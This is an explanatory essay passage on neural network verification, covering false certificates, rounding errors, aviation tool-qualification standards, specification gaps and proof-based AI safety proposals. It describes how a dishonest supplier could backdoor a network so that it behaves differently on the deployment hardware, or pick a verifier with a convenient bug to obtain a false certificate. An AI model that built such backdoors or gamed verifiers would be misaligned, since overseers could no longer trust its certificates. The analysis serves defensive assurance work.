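The harm a false certificate can do depends on who relies on it and whether anyone gains from the error. A developer who checks their own network has to worry only about accidental errors. If strangers can choose the inputs, one of them may search for the rare input that rounding pushes across a boundary. A supplier who needs a certificate to sell a network may design the network so that the verifier wrongly certifies it.

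### Developers, users and suppliers

For an honest developer, bugs in the verifier are a bigger danger than rounding. The pooling error in auto_LiRPA could affect anyone whose pooling stride differed from the window size, and Marabou's false proofs involved ordinary trained transformers. Murray, by contrast, found no counterexamples at standard radii for unaltered networks. Two fairly easy precautions are to verify the version that will ship, after any conversion to 8-bit integers, and to run a second verifier that shares no code with the first.

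A hostile user cannot change the network but can submit borderline inputs, as in Jia and Rinard's attack. If the developer has certified only a fixed set of test pictures, the user can more easily submit an input that resembles none of them. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that nobody has a precise definition of the inputs a network will receive in use, so developers usually approximate them with small regions around known examples. The certificate does not apply outside those regions, even in exact arithmetic. The ACAS Xu properties leave fewer inputs uncovered because they apply to whole ranges of flight situations.

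A dishonest supplier could use most of the specially built networks described in earlier sections. They include the neuron that a solver rounds to zero, the backdoors that respond to the hardware or software, the classifier that recognises noisy copies of the test pictures, and the network with a million added to its hidden neurons. An authority that runs the verifier itself is still exposed, because the verifier gives the wrong answer on the authority's computer too. A supplier that can choose the verifier may not even need a new attack, because it can try several and submit the result from whichever has a convenient bug. It is therefore safer for the authority to choose the verifier, keep its test inputs secret and specify the environment in which the network may run.

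### What aviation rules require of a tool

Aviation has detailed rules about when a developer may trust a tool. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, an applicant must qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. The companion standard DO-330, published in 2011, describes how to qualify tools at five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on what the tool does and on how serious a failure of the aircraft's software would be, which is rated from A (catastrophic) to D (minor).

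| What the tool does | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and its result also justifies skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks the software and replaces only that check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A neural network verifier belongs in one of the lower two rows. At TQL-5, the applicant states what the tool must do in its working environment and shows by testing that it does so, without examining how the developers wrote it. Queries with known answers, such as those in SoundnessBench, would suit these tests, although that benchmark missed some large errors that its designers planted. TQL-4 also requires evidence about the tool's requirements and development, which is harder to supply if the verifier depends on a commercial solver whose methods are secret.

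Proof checking could make this much easier. The rule applies only to output that nobody checks, so an applicant could argue that a qualified proof checker removes the need to qualify the verifier. The argument would not cover steps outside the proof, such as Marabou's initial simplification of the query.

DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, deals more directly with false proofs. It requires the applicant to justify that the method is sound, and to state and justify the assumptions behind each analysis, including those about the target computer. An applicant who uses formal analysis must still run tests on that computer. DO-178C separately requires source code reviews to cover floating-point arithmetic. An applicant who proves a property of the real-arithmetic network therefore has to explain why rounding on the aircraft's computer cannot invalidate the proof. A bound like Murray's could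 supply that explanation, but merely asserting that float32 is accurate enough could not, at least for a network from an untrusted supplier.

These standards were not written for machine learning. Under them, developers must trace each piece of code back to a requirement, which nobody can do for an individual weight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has addressed this in a series of concept papers on "learning assurance". In the second issue, from March 2024, EASA asks applicants to verify the stability and robustness of the trained model, and to do the same for the version that runs on the aircraft. They must also show that conversion and optimization have not harmed the model's properties, and assess how differences between the development and target platforms could affect its behaviour. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on a formal proposal for AI trustworthiness,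 NPA 2025-07.

In April 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a report on where proofs could supply some of this evidence. Its example is a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical part will last. Collins has also contributed such networks to the verification competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, it wanted to give researchers a realistic aviation problem, because approval will require evidence that a network has no unintended behaviour.

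The Collins benchmark shows what such evidence might look like. Its queries cover properties such as whether the estimate stays stable when between 2 and 16 sensor readings change by 5% to 40%, whether it moves in the right direction when readings shift, and whether it stays within an expected range under given conditions. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 queries, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Some of the tools share code or developers, so they are not fully independent, but their agreement makes it unlikely that the proofs result from an ordinary bug. It is much weaker evidence that the proofs hold under rounding on the aircraft, because most of these tools assume real arithmetic.

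SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, began work in 2019 on a joint process standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its drafts call for a description of the trained model that is precise enough for engineers to reproduce the model exactly or approximately. For a floating-point network, exact reproduction would require the same order of operations, and approximate reproduction needs a stated tolerance. The tolerance is useful to a verifier only if it holds for every input in the region being verified, not just for the test set.

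Carmakers follow a similar principle under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. It requires developers to assess whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely someone is to notice. The less likely that is, the more evidence they need to justify trusting the tool. By these criteria, a false "unsat" without a proof is the worst case, because no later step is designed to catch it.

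### A problem of languages or of specifications

Cordeiro and colleagues see the gap between the verified model and the running code as a programming-language problem. The verifier proves properties of an ONNX file, and there is no translation from that file back to the developer's program. The researchers note that most verification publications still assume the guarantee carries over to the original program.

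The ONNX file format does not define the network precisely enough to support that assumption. Its documentation describes convolution in one sentence, as an operator that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". For details of some other operations, it refers readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow. Two programmers could follow the documentation correctly and still implement different networks from the same file. A working group is preparing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

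Cordeiro and colleagues would ideally like a single language in which a developer could write the network and its training program, state the required properties, and prove them. They favour dependent types, which let a programmer include a property in a type so that the compiler rejects code that lacks the corresponding proof. These properties could also concern floating-point numbers. None of the existing tools they compared had all five features they wanted, and α,β-CROWN had none. TorchLean has since implemented part of this idea, though its exact float32 model is very slow.

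A more practical view is that rounding errors hardly matter compared with the choice of what to prove. An example from *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* helps to weigh the two. A network controls the brakes of a car that is catching up with another. If v is the closing speed and p the gap between the cars, the network must brake with a deceleration of at least B whenever

p > v²/(2B).

The right-hand side is the distance the car needs to lose its closing speed. A further proof shows that the cars never collide if the network always obeys this rule and the car ahead keeps a constant speed.

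If v is 20 metres per second and B is 8 metres per second squared, the required gap is 25 metres. If a rounding error reduces the braking to 7.9999, the car needs another 0.3 millimetres. The proof then strictly no longer applies, but a developer could repair it by assuming a deceleration of 7.99, which adds about 3 centimetres to the gap. On a wet road where the tyres can manage only 5, the car needs 40 metres. The original theorem is still correct because it assumes braking of 8, but a car that keeps only the 25-metre gap hits the one in front.

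Cordeiro and colleagues cite an image recognition experiment in which accuracy differed by 6% once the researchers took the whole pipeline into account, including camera noise and image processing. By contrast, rounding differences between ordinary float32 systems changed no labels in Rane's image recognition tests.

A specification can also be wrong in a less obvious way, by including inputs that cannot occur. Suppose a network receives the answer to a yes-or-no question as 1 or 0. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that verifiers usually allow every value in between, because checking the two cases separately takes a lot of computation when there are many such inputs. The verifier may then report a counterexample where the input is 0.97, which is not a possible answer.

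The gap between the formal property and what it is meant to represent is wider for text. The safeNLP benchmark uses small classifiers that detect, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. According to Ladner and colleagues, its designers generate variations of a sentence, use a language model to convert each into a list of 30 numbers, and draw the smallest box that contains all the lists. The verifier proves that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that computes the numbers.

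The practical view is therefore reasonable for an honest developer, whose rounding errors are usually tiny, but a dishonest supplier can deliberately make them large. In the braking example, the supplier could use one of Szász and colleagues' detectors to release the brakes whenever the car's processor adds numbers in a different order from the verifier's. A better specification would not help, because the verifier would wrongly report that the network met that one too. Nor would a perfect account of floating point help if the specification assumed a dry road and the road was wet.

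### Proposals to base AI safety on proof

Some researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee to very capable AI systems. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that humans can control an AI much more capable than themselves only if they have mathematical proof that it meets their requirements. Because checking a proof is far easier than finding one, they propose using a simple program to check proofs written by an untrusted AI. They do not expect to prove much about a large network directly, so they hope that AI tools will extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program that is easier to verify.

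*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general scheme with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm rather than absolute.

Critics have mostly questioned the model of the world that a proof relies on. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that a proof concerns symbols, not physical reality, and that nobody can model things such as human bodies or societies accurately enough for the strongest promised guarantees. Supporters can reply that engineers already rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft, and that a stated model at least gives people something definite to examine and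 correct.

False certificates raise a narrower objection, that the proof may not apply to the AI that is running. This objection would remain even if the world model were perfect. Rewriting a network as an ordinary program could avoid much of the floating-point problem, especially if the program used only whole numbers, but users would then have to run the program instead of the network. If they kept running the network and used the program only to explain it, they would need a second proof that the program matches the network.

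Recent work on language models shows how hard that second proof is. Researchers often study a model by training simpler stand-ins for parts of it, whose active features are easier to interpret. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses verification methods to calculate upper bounds on how far a stand-in can differ from the part of GPT-2 it represents when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. The bounds were looser in later layers. Attacks also found larger actual differences there, so the verifier's overestimation was not the only cause.

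Training the stand-in for one layer with verification in mind reduced the guaranteed maximum difference by about 90%, but the verifier could still guarantee that only two or three of the twenty strongest features would stay among the strongest. This may be partly due to GPT-2, whose predicted next word changed in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym. A safety proof that relied on those features would apply to the original sentence but might not hold for a paraphrase.

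In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) changed the model to make it verifiable. He trained a network of GPT-2's size with simpler components, removed its normalization layers, and replaced attention heads with short programs. He then proved that a small circuit in the rebuilt model correctly chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Computing the proofs took 67 seconds. Somani states that they apply to the rebuilt model, not the original, and to the circuit computed in exact fractions, "not bit-for-bit PyTorch floating-point execution". He also recorded a prompt outside the list for which the property fails.

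### The distance to today's language models

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the VGG-16 benchmark, which allow changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 input values. The largest open-weight language models have a trillion parameters or more, at least 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Ladner and colleagues report that no tool proved any of the 45 properties of three traffic-sign classifiers, each with fewer than two million parameters. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the properties, and no tool settled the other nine. A very large network can also be simple. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, computed bounds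 for a network with more than a billion weights, but it had only one hidden layer and served to measure memory use.

The architecture is a more serious obstacle. The competition's two vision transformers have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the queries about them unsettled. The smallest GPT-2, released in 2019, has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Ladner and Althoff write that their verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, so they build a new region from sampled inputs at each layer instead of carrying one region through the whole network. The guarantees for separate layers therefore do not combine into a guarantee for GPT-2.

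*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers the whole of GPT-2, but its method approximates how the model responds to small changes and corrects for this empirically, by multiplying the estimated error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, some of its certificates were false. With a factor of 2, random sampling and attacks refuted none of the certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but the share certified at a radius of 0.002 fell from 54% to 40%. Jia and Rinard rejected this kind of safety margin for image classifiers. A factor of 2 may work well on the models tested, but nobody has proved that it is enough.

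Proofs exist for much larger models, but they concern whether a calculation was carried out correctly, not whether the answer was safe. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system that lets a provider prove that it carried out randomly selected parts of a calculation correctly, and applies it to Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Such a proof can help a customer detect that a provider has secretly substituted a cheaper model, but the paper does not claim that checking a few parts authenticates the whole calculation. The system uses integer versions of the weights, so it is again unclear whether the proof concerns the right model. In the paper's fidelity test, the most likely next token matched at only about 85% of 334,705 positions.

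A safety property for a language model would also have to cover an enormous number of prompts. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or word fragments), so there are about 4 × 10^37 prompts of eight tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only run the model may have to try every one in the worst case. A verifier that analyses the weights could avoid this if somebody described the relevant prompts compactly, as a box describes all small changes to a picture. Nobody has such a description for "every request for help with a weapon", and the matching condition on the answers would be just as hard to write.

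The number formats used for language models make rounding error much harder to bound than it is in the networks discussed so far. A common format is bfloat16, which has 8 significant bits and a unit roundoff of about 0.4%, eight times that of float16. Some models use even coarser formats: DeepSeek released V3 in 2024 with 8-bit floating-point weights, and OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025 with most of its weights in a 4-bit format. When Murray allowed for rounding in float16, neither verifier he tested could certify any picture, even for small classifiers. The error per operation may be smaller in language models, because GPUs usually add up the products in float32 and round only the total, but language models have many more layers in which errors can grow.

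Rounding also has more chances to change the result in a language model. An image classifier makes one decision per picture, while a language model makes one for every token, and each token becomes input for the ones after it. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. If such ties occurred once in a thousand tokens, most long answers would contain one by chance, whereas an attacker has to construct such a borderline case for an image classifier.
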